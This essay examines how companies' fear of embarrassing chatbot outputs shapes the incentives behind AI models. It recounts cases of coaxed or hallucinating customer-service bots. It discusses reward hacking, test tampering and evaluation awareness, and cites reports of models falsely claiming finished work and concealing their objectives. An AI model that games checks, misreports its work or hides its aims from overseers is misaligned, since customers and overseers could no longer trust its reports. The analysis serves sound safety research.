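# How corporate buyers' fear of embarrassing AI outputs shapes model behavior

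## What companies buy, and which failures embarrass them

Most companies that use artificial intelligence buy access to a large language model, a program that generates text in reply to text, instead of training their own. They use it under their own names, for example in a customer-service chat or a shopping app. If the model produces something offensive, false or ridiculous, customers read it as the company's own words. Buyers therefore have a reason to prefer models that avoid such output, and developers who want to sell to them have a reason to supply those models.

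Observers of the industry disagree about how buyers' fear of embarrassment affects the models. It might mostly make models careful with wording, or it might push developers toward systems that stay honest and under control even when nobody is checking. It might also matter very little next to price and capability. Much depends on who buys what from whom, and on which failures buyers see.

### From the developer to the customer

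A model developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains a model and sells access to it, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets the buyer's software send text to the model and get text back. The fee rises with the amount of text. Many buyers get the same access through a cloud service from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, which rent out computing power and offer models alongside it. Others instead buy a finished chatbot from a specialist firm that has built it on someone else's model. The deploying company then puts the model into its own products or operations, and the end user types the question.

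The deploying company has some control of its own. It writes the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before any user message (such as "answer only questions about parcels"). It can also add guardrails, which are filters or rules outside the model that check its inputs or outputs. Fear of embarrassment may therefore lead the company to change these controls without changing the model itself.

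Outsiders often cannot tell whose model they are talking to. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, had a language model classify 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. Of the 1,561 reports from 2025, only 19.2% mentioned an outside AI supplier. Microsoft appeared in 98 of them, Google in 47, Amazon in 42 and OpenAI in 38. Another 65 indicated that the company relied on an outside supplier but didn't name it.

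So when an output goes wrong, the end user blames the company whose name is on the screen. The marketing press takes this for granted: the title of Spot and Web's *Quando il chatbot sbaglia, il cliente se la prende con il brand* (2026) translates as "When the chatbot gets it wrong, the customer blames the brand". The deploying company can blame the chatbot vendor or the developer, but its customers have no dealings with either. Developers tend to blame those who use their systems. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) read what the ten largest listed American technology companies tell investors about AI, and found that they often blame wider harms on misuse by third parties and rarely on their own part in building the systems. Meta, for instance, warned that it "may not have insight into, or control over" what third parties do with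 the technology.

Companies that deploy models want what advertisers call brand safety. The term began in advertising, where it meant keeping a company's advertisements away from material that would embarrass it, such as an extremist video. When a model answers customers on a company's behalf, any embarrassing material is the company's own speech, so the company can't solve the problem by moving its advertisements.

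### Five public embarrassments

The oldest and best-known case began on November 11, 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, when Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that people who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out requests after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the refund. Air Canada refused, though one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

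British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it could not be held liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

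Writers on AI often cite the ruling, but the chatbot may not have used a language model, though this doesn't affect the legal point. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and Moffatt used it 19 days before ChatGPT came out, when many such bots gave scripted answers.

The next two cases come from users who set out to make a bot misbehave. In December 2023, Chris Bakke got a California Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a new car for one dollar and to call the offer legally binding, a phrase he had supplied. This case also involved a vendor, Fullpath, which sells chatbots to car dealers. According to trustmeimhuman's *How an AI Concierge Cost a Brand $30 Billion*, Fullpath logged about 3,000 hostile attempts while the story was spreading and patched 300 dealer sites within 48 hours. The dealership's bot was gone within the week, and nobody sued.

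A month later Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, could not get the chatbot of the parcel company DPD to find his missing parcel, so he asked it to swear and to criticize DPD. It did both, calling DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*). One post about it drew 800,000 views in 24 hours (PYMNTS, *In the GenAI Era, Why Are Customer Service Chatbots Dumb?*). DPD told the BBC that an error had occurred after a system update and that it had disabled the AI element immediately (Fox Business, *DPD AI error causes chatbot to swear*).

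In April 2025, a support bot embarrassed the AI company that ran it. Some users of Cursor, an AI coding tool from the startup Anysphere, were logged out when they switched devices. When they wrote to support, "Sam" replied by email that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Sam was a bot, and it had made up the policy in reply to ordinary support questions. This kind of confident invention is called hallucination. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the story spread quickly through developer forums, some users reported canceling their subscriptions, and cofounder Michael Truell apologized on Reddit. Anysphere also offered refunds and began to label AI-written support replies, according to Particle.news' *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations*.

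The fifth case was merely odd. In February 2026 customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths reported that its assistant, Olive, had produced messages about having a mother who was angry with it. Woolworths, which had designed Olive to feel like a friendly companion, adjusted the assistant. The Robin Report's *Woolworths’ Chatbot Went Rogue* attributes the customers' unease to that design. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) groups the episode with those at Air Canada and DPD, an example of how each new story tends to bring the old ones back into the news.

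The direct costs in these cases were small. The airline had to pay only C$812, and the publicity did more damage, along with the loss of any customers who left because of it. The law is less clear when the customer has coaxed the bot. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, discusses a small British business whose chatbot, after an hour of persuasion, gave a customer a code for 80% off an order worth thousands of pounds. The business canceled the order. The story rests on a social media post, but it raises the question of who should bear the loss when the customer had good reason to doubt the offer. Moffatt had asked a plain question and had no such reason to doubt the answer.

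### How common the worry is

Companies listed in the United States must describe their most significant risks each year in a filing called Form 10-K. The Conference Board, a business research group, reviewed the 10-Ks filed by August 15, 2025 by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Its *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 72% of the companies named AI as a material risk, up from 12% in 2023. The AI risk they cited most often was harm to reputation (38%), followed by cybersecurity (20%). The share of companies naming AI as a material risk had reached 83% as of December 2025, according to its later *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*.

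The 38% covers much more than offensive chatbot output. The Conference Board uses a broad definition of AI that includes robotics and automation, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. Within the reputational group, 45 companies worried about AI projects that fail to deliver and 24 about mishandled private data. Another figure is closest to the fear of embarrassing outputs: 42 companies, about one in twelve of the index, wrote about consumer-facing AI, meaning errors, inappropriate responses or breakdowns in front of customers.

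Reputation ranks lower in academic counts. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies of all sizes and found AI in the risk sections of 4% of filings for 2020 and 43% for 2024. Two of them labeled the AI risk sentences of 50 companies by hand. Legal risks took up an average of 11 sentences per filing, competitive risks 8 and reputational risks 2. Jaworski and Sutton found reputational or ethical AI risk in 15.9% of the 2025 UK reports, behind competition, cybersecurity, operational failure and regulation. Their classifier's labels only loosely matched a human reader's on these categories, so the 15.9% is approximate.

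Little of this language is specific. By Jaworski and Sutton's standard, a substantive disclosure describes how the harm would occur and gives concrete controls, named systems or targets. In 2025, 41.2% of the British reports mentioned AI risk, but only 4.3% met that standard. Filings rarely mention actual failures. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took 307 incidents involving US-listed companies from a public database of AI failures and searched each company's filings from the twelve months after the incident. The filings specifically mentioned four incidents and disclosed a legal consequence of three more. These seven mostly involved large losses or formal proceedings, such as the roughly $304 million loss reported by the property company Zillow. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for most of the 307 incidents, so the result is a poor guide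 to retailers and airlines. Still, it suggests that companies seldom consider embarrassment on social media material to investors.

The filings show that large companies worry about embarrassing AI outputs. But they are weak evidence of what those companies will pay for when they choose a model, because a risk factor takes almost no effort to write and lawyers have every reason to add one.

### What a reader of outputs would notice

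In all five cases, the failure was text that a customer could photograph and post. Content-level caution guards against most such failures. It is a model's tendency to refuse, soften or avoid outputs that would look bad if someone read or quoted them. Its plainest form is refusing a request. Too much caution leads to over-refusal, in which the model declines harmless requests. For example, an airline's assistant that would not discuss a death in the family would be useless to someone in Moffatt's position. Buyers can see this fault too, because customers complain about it.

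Researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, worry at least as much about traits that a sample of ordinary outputs does not reveal. These deeper alignment properties include being honest when unobserved, staying within authorized actions, and not pursuing hidden aims. They matter most in an agent, a model that uses tools to take actions over many steps. One common way to fall short is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of a task without achieving its purpose.

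| Property | Example | Would a buyer who reads a thousand ordinary outputs notice its absence? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean language (content) | The assistant answers an angry customer without swearing | Yes, unless only unusual requests bring the swearing out |
| Refusing what would look bad (content) | The assistant declines to write a poem mocking its owner | Only if some of the thousand users asked for such a thing |
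| Honesty when unobserved (deeper) | The model reports that a file would not open, and does not invent its contents | No; an invented summary reads like a real one |
| Staying within authorized actions (deeper) | An agent with orders only to read a customer database leaves it unchanged | No; the damage is in the database, and the reply looks normal |
| Doing the task without reward hacking (deeper) | The model repairs faulty code and does not tamper with the test | No; the report reads "test passed" either way |
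| No hidden aims (deeper) | The model behaves the same whether or not anyone is monitoring it | No; ordinary outputs fit both possibilities |

Factual accuracy does not fit neatly into either group. The replies from Air Canada's and Cursor's bots were polite and fluent, and a reader who did not know the company's real policy would have approved both. Catching the errors would have required checking each answer against the policy rather than more caution about tone.

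Reading a thousand outputs can also miss rare failures, even failures of content. If each reply independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a swear word, a buyer who reads a thousand replies has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing at least one. If the rate is one in ten thousand, the chance drops below 10%. The public keeps reading after the buyer stops, and some people try hard to produce a bad reply, as Fullpath learned, so with enough customers a content failure will probably come out.

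Reading more outputs helps much less with the deeper properties, because the evidence is in a log of actions or in situations that never arose in the sample. Deliberate tests can create such situations, but a model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and this can make its behavior unrepresentative. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it, and for these properties a model comes close to being one. The harm may also be an externality, meaning that it falls on people who were not party to the sale. If one company's agent damages another company's systems, the first company's reputation is at risk only if someone traces the damage back to it.

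## The view that buyers reward cautious wording and neglect alignment

A company that deploys a model to customers can learn within hours that the model swore at one of them, but may never learn that it invented the contents of a file. Some people who work on alignment infer that buyers will pay for careful wording and neglect deeper alignment. A stronger version of the view is that this demand makes alignment worse by drawing effort away from it. An early statement of the view, however, was about the reputation of alignment research. If companies presented inoffensive chatbots as a result of that research, people who disliked the chatbots might turn against it.

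### Inoffensive systems and the good name of alignment

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, raised this worry in the 2022 post *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*. He treated alignment as a purely technical problem and worked on it mainly because of the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction, which he put at around 10–20%.

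A developer who had solved that problem could choose whether a model writes sexual content or discusses current politics. Christiano wanted customers, developers and regulators to make such choices, and he thought people's opinions of those choices should have little to do with their opinions of alignment. He feared that companies would use alignment techniques to train "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems" and that these would be seen as the field's key successes. Frustrated users would then think alignment meant making AI inoffensive, and might oppose the work meant to prevent a catastrophe.

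Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, answered with "a reply but not an objection". He accepted the worry but rejected the idea that work on existential safety (preventing catastrophes on the scale of extinction) is separate from work on present systems. He argued that present harms matter in themselves and that researchers who work on them learn lessons they can use later. For example, self-driving cars will not go well until engineers get better at making systems robust and detecting anomalies, and good recommender systems must distinguish what people want from what they seem to want. He also thought the field needed allies. He considered it "empirically, overwhelmingly clear" that existential-safety researchers caused more of the backlash by ignoring near-term work than companies did with overly cautious chatbots. He based this mostly on his own conversations with people who felt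 dismissed.

Christiano and Casper disagree less than the titles suggest. Christiano also wanted to test alignment techniques on existing systems, and was especially interested in training them to be honest. It is still unclear how much researchers can learn from a given piece of near-term work. Casper's best examples are hard engineering problems whose solutions would plausibly carry over to more powerful systems. Methods for keeping a parcel company's chatbot from swearing may carry over much less, so Casper could be right about near-term safety in general, and Christiano's complaint could still apply to brand safety.

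Neither post gives much of a reason why a company would want an inoffensive model. Yitz (2022), in *Public-facing Censorship Is Safety Theater*, had suggested earlier that year that companies want one more to protect themselves from liability than to protect users. Once a developer publishes enough detail for others to copy a model, Yitz argued, any harmful ability in it will be publicly available within months, so refusals in the developer's own version only change who gets blamed. Yitz advised companies to be open about this fear of liability, since "we'd get sued" annoys people less than "we know what's best for you".

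The post's evidence that such blocking had hurt the field was a few tweets, picked "more-or-less randomly" from a search. One commenter replied that the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics predated content filters and had other causes. The commenter also doubted that filters gave anyone false comfort, because most people could see that they were a patch.

### What companies call safety

By 2024 the complaint had reached the general press. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that "AI safety" had come to cover everything from human extinction to whether image generators draw people who are diverse enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for more than a decade, wanted separate names because "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks". Others feared that the term would become partisan, and that voters who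 associated "safety" with Google's Gemini drawing America's founding fathers as Black might also dismiss efforts to keep AI from helping to make biological weapons.

Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that this gets the history backwards. In her account, academics and technology companies' trust-and-safety teams defined the field first and always defined it broadly, and people worried about future advanced systems have tried to narrow it.

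Work on the concept of safety gives neither side a clear claim to the word. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from safety engineering, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. In AI, they argue, the word has spread to new kinds of harm and to milder ones, such as harm to mental wellbeing. Their two main examples of new kinds of harm are systemic injustice and existential risk, so by this standard the researchers who complain of losing the word had themselves stretched it. The podcast muckrAIkers, in *The Co-opting of Safety*, likewise accuses technology companies of taking over the word, but it also contrasts alignment with "real safety engineering". The loss may also have been temporary. According to *Alignment and safety part one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, "AI safety"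 is once again short for existential safety.

AI companies' priorities are consistent with this criticism but do not prove it. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on which harms the industry attends to, finds that discrimination and hate speech have been a primary safety concern in generative AI from the beginning. Hateful output embarrasses a company, but it also hurts the people it targets, so we would expect both brand-conscious and conscientious developers to prioritize preventing it.

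A related charge concerns how developers measure safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) define the title term as presenting gains in general capability as progress in safety. To see how easily this could happen, they combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve standard tests of abilities such as mathematics and reasoning into one capability score per model. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of tests along which the models differ most, and the resulting score accounted for 70.8% of the variation. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each of a range of safety benchmarks.

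Two benchmarks that developers use to measure alignment with human preferences correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote between the answers of two unnamed models. Ordinary capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. By this measure, the two alignment benchmarks were hardly distinguishable from capability tests, and a developer could raise its "alignment" score by training a larger model.

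Ren and colleagues discuss the argument that alignment in practice means "business alignment", or fitting models to customers' preferences about code completion, summarizing and copy editing. They list it among several "dubious intuitive arguments" for and against alignment research, and prefer to rely on the correlations. The correlations give the argument some support, because the benchmarks mostly reward competence at work people want done, but they don't show that buyers pay for caution. A company that chose its model by Chatbot Arena rank would have ended up with a capable model, careful or not. The correlations do indirectly support the view that buyers neglect alignment, since a buyer who wanted deeper alignment and looked for a score to judge it by could easily have paid for capability instead. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and later benchmarks may be better.

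### Paying for what one cannot judge

The economic argument that buyers neglect alignment starts with credence goods, a term Darby and Karni (1973) introduced in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. The term added to an older classification of search goods and experience goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which shoppers can inspect before buying, and wine as an example of an experience good, which they can judge only by drinking it. Repairs and medical treatment are credence goods, because customers may be unable to judge them even afterward. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) write in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the customer's worry "does not disappear even after repair and payment of the bill", since the mechanic may have charged for work that the car didn't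 need or that nobody did.

A model has features of all three. A buyer can test its tone before signing a contract and will learn within a few months of use how well it handles routine questions. But the buyer may not find out during the contract whether the model is honest when nobody checks.

Suppose two developers sell models that look alike to buyers, and one spends an extra $5 million a year on making its model honest when unobserved. Buyers as a group would pay $8 million for that honesty, but they won't pay more for either model because they can't tell which one has it. The careful developer is therefore $5 million worse off. If its owners stop accepting the loss, it cuts the work, and all buyers get the less honest model even though they would have paid more for the honesty than it cost.

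The argument assumes that no trustworthy outsider can certify the difference between an aligned model and a cautiously worded one, and that a careful developer can't build a reputation for alignment. If either assumption is false, the developer can recover some of the cost of alignment work. The argument also implies only that alignment is neglected, not that buyers' demand for polite output damages it.

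### A developer with two tasks

Buyers' demand for caution does damage only if effort spent on caution takes effort away from something else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, developed the general theory of an employer and a worker with several tasks. If pay depends only on the task the employer can measure, the worker may shift effort toward it and away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by test scores, for instance, may get less of whatever the tests leave out. The theory can explain why some employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well, because strongly rewarding the measured task could lose them more on other tasks than they gain on that one.

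A small version with numbers shows what the argument has to assume about AI. A developer chooses an amount of effort *c* on cautious content and an amount *d* on deeper properties. Buyers pay *s* for each unit of caution. They pay nothing for the deeper properties, which they can't see, but the developer has its own concern for them, worth *m* per unit. The developer maximizes

s·c + m·d − ½(c² + d² + 2κcd)

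The last part is the cost of effort, which rises faster as effort grows. κ (kappa), which lies between −1 and 1, measures how much the two kinds of work compete. If they need the same scarce engineers, κ is positive and doing more of one makes the other more expensive. If the same training methods help with both, κ is negative and doing more of one makes the other cheaper.

At the best choice, a little more effort of either kind brings in exactly what it costs. For caution this means s = c + κd, and for the deeper properties m = d + κc. Solving the two equations together gives

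c = (s − κm)/(1 − κ²)  and  d = (m − κs)/(1 − κ²)

as long as neither comes out negative. Now let buyers become more afraid of embarrassment, so that *s* rises from 1 to 1.5 while *m* stays at 1:

| κ | Effort on caution, *c* | Effort on deeper properties, *d* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the two compete) | rises from 0.67 to 1.33 | falls from 0.67 to 0.33 |
| 0 (no connection) | rises from 1 to 1.5 | stays at 1 |
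| −0.5 (each helps the other) | rises from 2 to 2.67 | rises from 2 to 2.33 |

In the first row, the extra demand for caution halves the work on deeper properties, although the developer cares about them as much as before. If *s* rose to 2, that work would stop. In the last row, the same demand has a benefit that no buyer asked for.

In the middle row, buyers' neglect does no harm. *d* stays at 1 however frightened they become, because it depends only on the developer's own concern. If buyers could see the deeper properties and paid 1 per unit for them, *d* would be 2.

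The model is an illustration, and its numbers don't describe any actual developer, but it separates two claims that people often confuse. The claim that buyers' fear of embarrassment harms deeper alignment requires evidence from training experiments that κ is above zero, while the claim of neglect requires only that buyers pay for caution and not for deeper alignment. The formula also keeps *m* fixed. If a public embarrassment led a developer's managers to take all safety work more seriously, *m* would rise along with *s*, and *d* might rise even where the two kinds of work compete.

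Protecting a company's name and telling the truth are different aims, so there is reason to expect some conflict between them. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) reports that some AI systems downplay controversies about their own creators. This finding concerns developers' reputations and is not evidence that buyers wanted such behavior, but it suggests that being tactful about a company can make a model less candid.

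### Costs that fall on others

Even a fully informed buyer might pay too little for alignment. Suppose a company's agent is likely to do $100,000 of damage to a supplier's computers, and the company itself would lose only $5,000 in apologies and staff time. Preventing the damage is worth up to $105,000 to the company and supplier together, but only $5,000 to the company, which chooses the model. Better tests would inform the buyer without changing this calculation. A law or contract that makes the company pay for the supplier's loss might change it.

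In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make the general point that private companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. They add that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. For example, the price of a system that makes fake intimate images of real people doesn't reflect the harm to those people. Competition adds to the problem, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Liability could make companies pay for the harms they cause, but Bengio and colleagues find it unclear how well existing law can do this when developers, application builders, deploying companies and users share responsibility.

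When a company harms other people and nobody sues, it suffers mainly through damage to its reputation. In its annual report of August 2018, which *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reproduces in part, Microsoft warns investors that if it offers AI products that are controversial because of their effect on human rights, privacy or employment, "we may experience brand or reputational harm". Annual reports exist to inform investors, so the focus on the company's own losses is no sign of callousness. But the wording accurately reflects that an effect on someone's privacy hurts the company only when it becomes controversial.

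### Training models to please customers

None of this reasoning is evidence about what commercial pressure does to an actual model. The nearest experiment is *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience and measured how their honesty changed. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

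The model wrote two versions for each training item. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different personalities, who commented on the versions and picked a favorite. In one training method, the model learned to imitate the version that most of them preferred. In another, which El and Zou call text feedback, it also learned to predict the comments. After training, GPT-4o, a stronger model, checked the output for falsehoods against the original description, biography or article. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

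These results are for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean that the audience liked the trained model no better than the untrained one.

| What the model wrote, and the fault | Model | Win rate after training | Faulty outputs before | Faulty outputs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales pitches: misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
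| Campaign statements: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Campaign statements: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media posts: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media posts: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The falsehoods were typically small. One product description didn't give the material of a watch case, and the untrained model didn't mention it either. After training with text feedback, the model added praise for the case's "soft and flexible silicone material". El and Zou also looked for populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior. With those included, faults became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and fault. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate.

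The relative increases make the changes seem larger than they are. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% rise comes from the text-feedback method, which increased sales by 5.9 points, and it amounts to about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. The largest effect, the near-tripling of disinformation in Qwen's posts, is harder to dismiss.

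The training also made the product descriptions more appealing to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's versions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. El and Zou then repeated the training with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of by personality. Misrepresentation in sales rose again, by 18.0% on average, and populism also rose again. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

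The experiment is indirect evidence about corporate buyers. Its shoppers, voters and readers chose between two messages, while a company choosing a model can run tests, ask for references and cancel later. More important, nobody in the experiment was afraid of embarrassment. The simulated shoppers saw only the pitches, so they could not catch the invented silicone, and no angry customers returned the case. A retailer would hear from such customers, and after the Air Canada ruling it has some reason to think it would have to pay. Fear of embarrassment could therefore discourage the dishonesty that El and Zou found, at least where customers discover the truth. In the terms of the two-task model, El and Zou rewarded persuasiveness rather than caution, and found that persuasiveness often competes with honesty. That supports the general idea that rewarding what a judge can see may damage what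 it can't, but it doesn't show whether rewarding caution has the same effect.

Reports from people who use commercial models for demanding work are less controlled but closer to the market. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post by a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes months of work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks, the models often skipped the harder parts and then reported that they had finished. It seemed to the researcher that models were improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially where the work is hard to check. The researcher concedes that few customers use the models for long autonomous tasks near the limit of the models' abilities.

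This version of the view gives buyers more credit than the earlier ones. Companies lose money on unfinished work as well as on rude replies, so they have a reason to demand better once they notice, and the author expected the easily noticed faults to improve fairly quickly. He gave a probability of about 70% that the behavior he described would be much reduced within a year, on tasks as hard for the new models as his had been for the old ones. He doubted that commercial incentives alone would fix the same fault in work that even experts struggle to judge, such as research on how to align more powerful systems. If he is right, buyers neglect whatever they can't check, but some parts of alignment are within their ability to check.

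## The view that corporate demand rewards real safety

Executives at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argue that corporate demand rewards real safety. A bank or a hospital has so much to lose from a bad output, they say, that it looks for a model it can trust, and its money then pays for work that alignment researchers also want done. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly because they thought OpenAI put commercial products ahead of safety. Anthropic's success with business customers is therefore the most obvious evidence for this view, though its executives also have the most to gain if others believe it.

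### Trust as a selling point

According to Kahn's Fortune feature *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that companies want. His explanation was that "Businesses value trust and reliability".

Amodei also compared business customers with consumers. He argued that a developer that serves consumers tends to end up selling their attention to advertisers, and so has a reason to make its products addictive. His examples of the result were "AI slop" and chatbots that act as "AI girlfriends". He didn't object to such products in principle, but said "I'm not sure the incentives point toward the good way". The argument is plausible when the customer is a bank that wants its paperwork done. It is weaker when the customer makes its own money from attention, since a social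 media company that buys access to a model may want it to be just as addictive.

The feature's most specific evidence concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its restrictions. According to Kahn, many business customers feel that Claude is harder to jailbreak than its rivals, whether the user wants hate speech, company secrets or instructions for a biological weapon. Nick Johnston, who leads strategic technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, said that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. Kahn adds that independent safety benchmarks support this impression.

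Jailbreak resistance supports the view because a company that pays to prevent one kind of harm can help prevent others. A retailer that fears hate speech under its own name would probably pay nothing extra to stop strangers from building weapons, but its money helps to do so if the same training and filters obstruct both. Even complete jailbreak resistance, however, would not ensure that a model reports its own work accurately.

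Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of principles, a method it calls constitutional AI, and removes certain dangerous material, such as some papers on viruses, from the training data. Some of Claude's resistance to jailbreaks, however, comes from outside the model. Anthropic runs separate AI models, called constitutional classifiers, that screen prompts for jailbreak attempts and check Claude's outputs. A customer who reports that Claude is hard to jailbreak is therefore judging the model and the classifiers together.

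Kate Jensen, who heads Anthropic's business in the Americas, described what customers want with a question: "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" A model that does is useful to a buyer, and the description also sounds like alignment. But a model can fail to do what it was asked because it is incompetent, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 did when Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs had it run vending machines at Anthropic's headquarters. It told employees to pay into an account that didn't exist and stocked expensive tungsten cubes. A shopkeeper would notice such mistakes in the books and demand a better model, but might never learn of a failure the model hid.

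### What won the customers

Anthropic has won business customers. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, estimated that the company had about a third of the enterprise market, against 25% for OpenAI and about 20% for Google. OpenAI disputes those numbers, but figures both companies gave investors in the summer of 2025 also put Anthropic ahead in API revenue, by $3.1 billion to $2.9 billion. In April 2026, Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to data from the finance company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

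Safety may have had little to do with Claude's success with corporate customers. Kahn himself writes that Claude has been winning them "largely because it performs better than rivals at tasks businesses care about", above all writing software. The design company Figma chose it for the quality of its code, and IBM liked how well it handled old programming languages. Microsoft found it better than OpenAI's models at spreadsheets and presentations. The drug company Novo Nordisk used it to cut the time needed to prepare clinical trial reports from at least 12 weeks to about 10 to 15 minutes. The Salesforce case is the only one in the feature where customers gave security as their reason.

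Anthropic's results in the third quarter of 2026 also suggest that performance matters a great deal. Revenue grew 45% over three months to $16.8 billion, which was slow by the company's standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to a temporary decline in the practical quality of its models relative to OpenAI's, though he also mentions data-retention issues with one model and a possible seasonal dip. If he is right, a reputation for safety did not prevent the slowdown when a rival's product improved.

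Supporters of the view can reply that safety may work as a threshold. A hospital might rule out any model that leaks patient records and then choose the most capable of those that remain. If it chose Claude, it would give performance as the reason, even though it would have ruled Claude out without the security work. This is a reasonable account of how cautious industries buy things, and it fits what Johnston said about finance and health care. But a developer gains nothing from exceeding the threshold, and the threshold covers only what the hospital thinks to check.

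A cleaner test would compare two models with the same ability and price, where buyers believed one was safer. Sales figures alone can't provide this comparison because developers change ability, price and safety together from one release to the next.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic gave a second account of its customers in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. American companies must give investors this document before first selling shares to the public. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks to the business, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). One risk is that damage to the company's reputation could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protections in their contracts.

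The passage concerns Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic expects the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whichever side wins.

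In this example, customers might leave because the company kept a restriction that its leaders considered responsible, even though the model hadn't failed. Customers reward a good reputation, which a safety decision can damage. A developer may also keep a reputation for safety that its latest model doesn't deserve. Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". If the developer can't measure a decline in alignment, its customers are unlikely to notice one.

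A reputation can still reward real safety if lapses come to light often enough. Suppose customers trust the developer in the earlier example because it spends an extra $5 million a year on honesty, and it would lose $100 million in business if the public learned it had stopped. Stopping would save $5 million a year, so a developer that cared only about profit would keep up the work as long as the chance of exposure was above 5% a year. Swearing is almost certain to be exposed, but the chance could easily be below 5% for dishonesty that leaves no trace in ordinary outputs. Customers' trust would then give the developer too little reason to continue.

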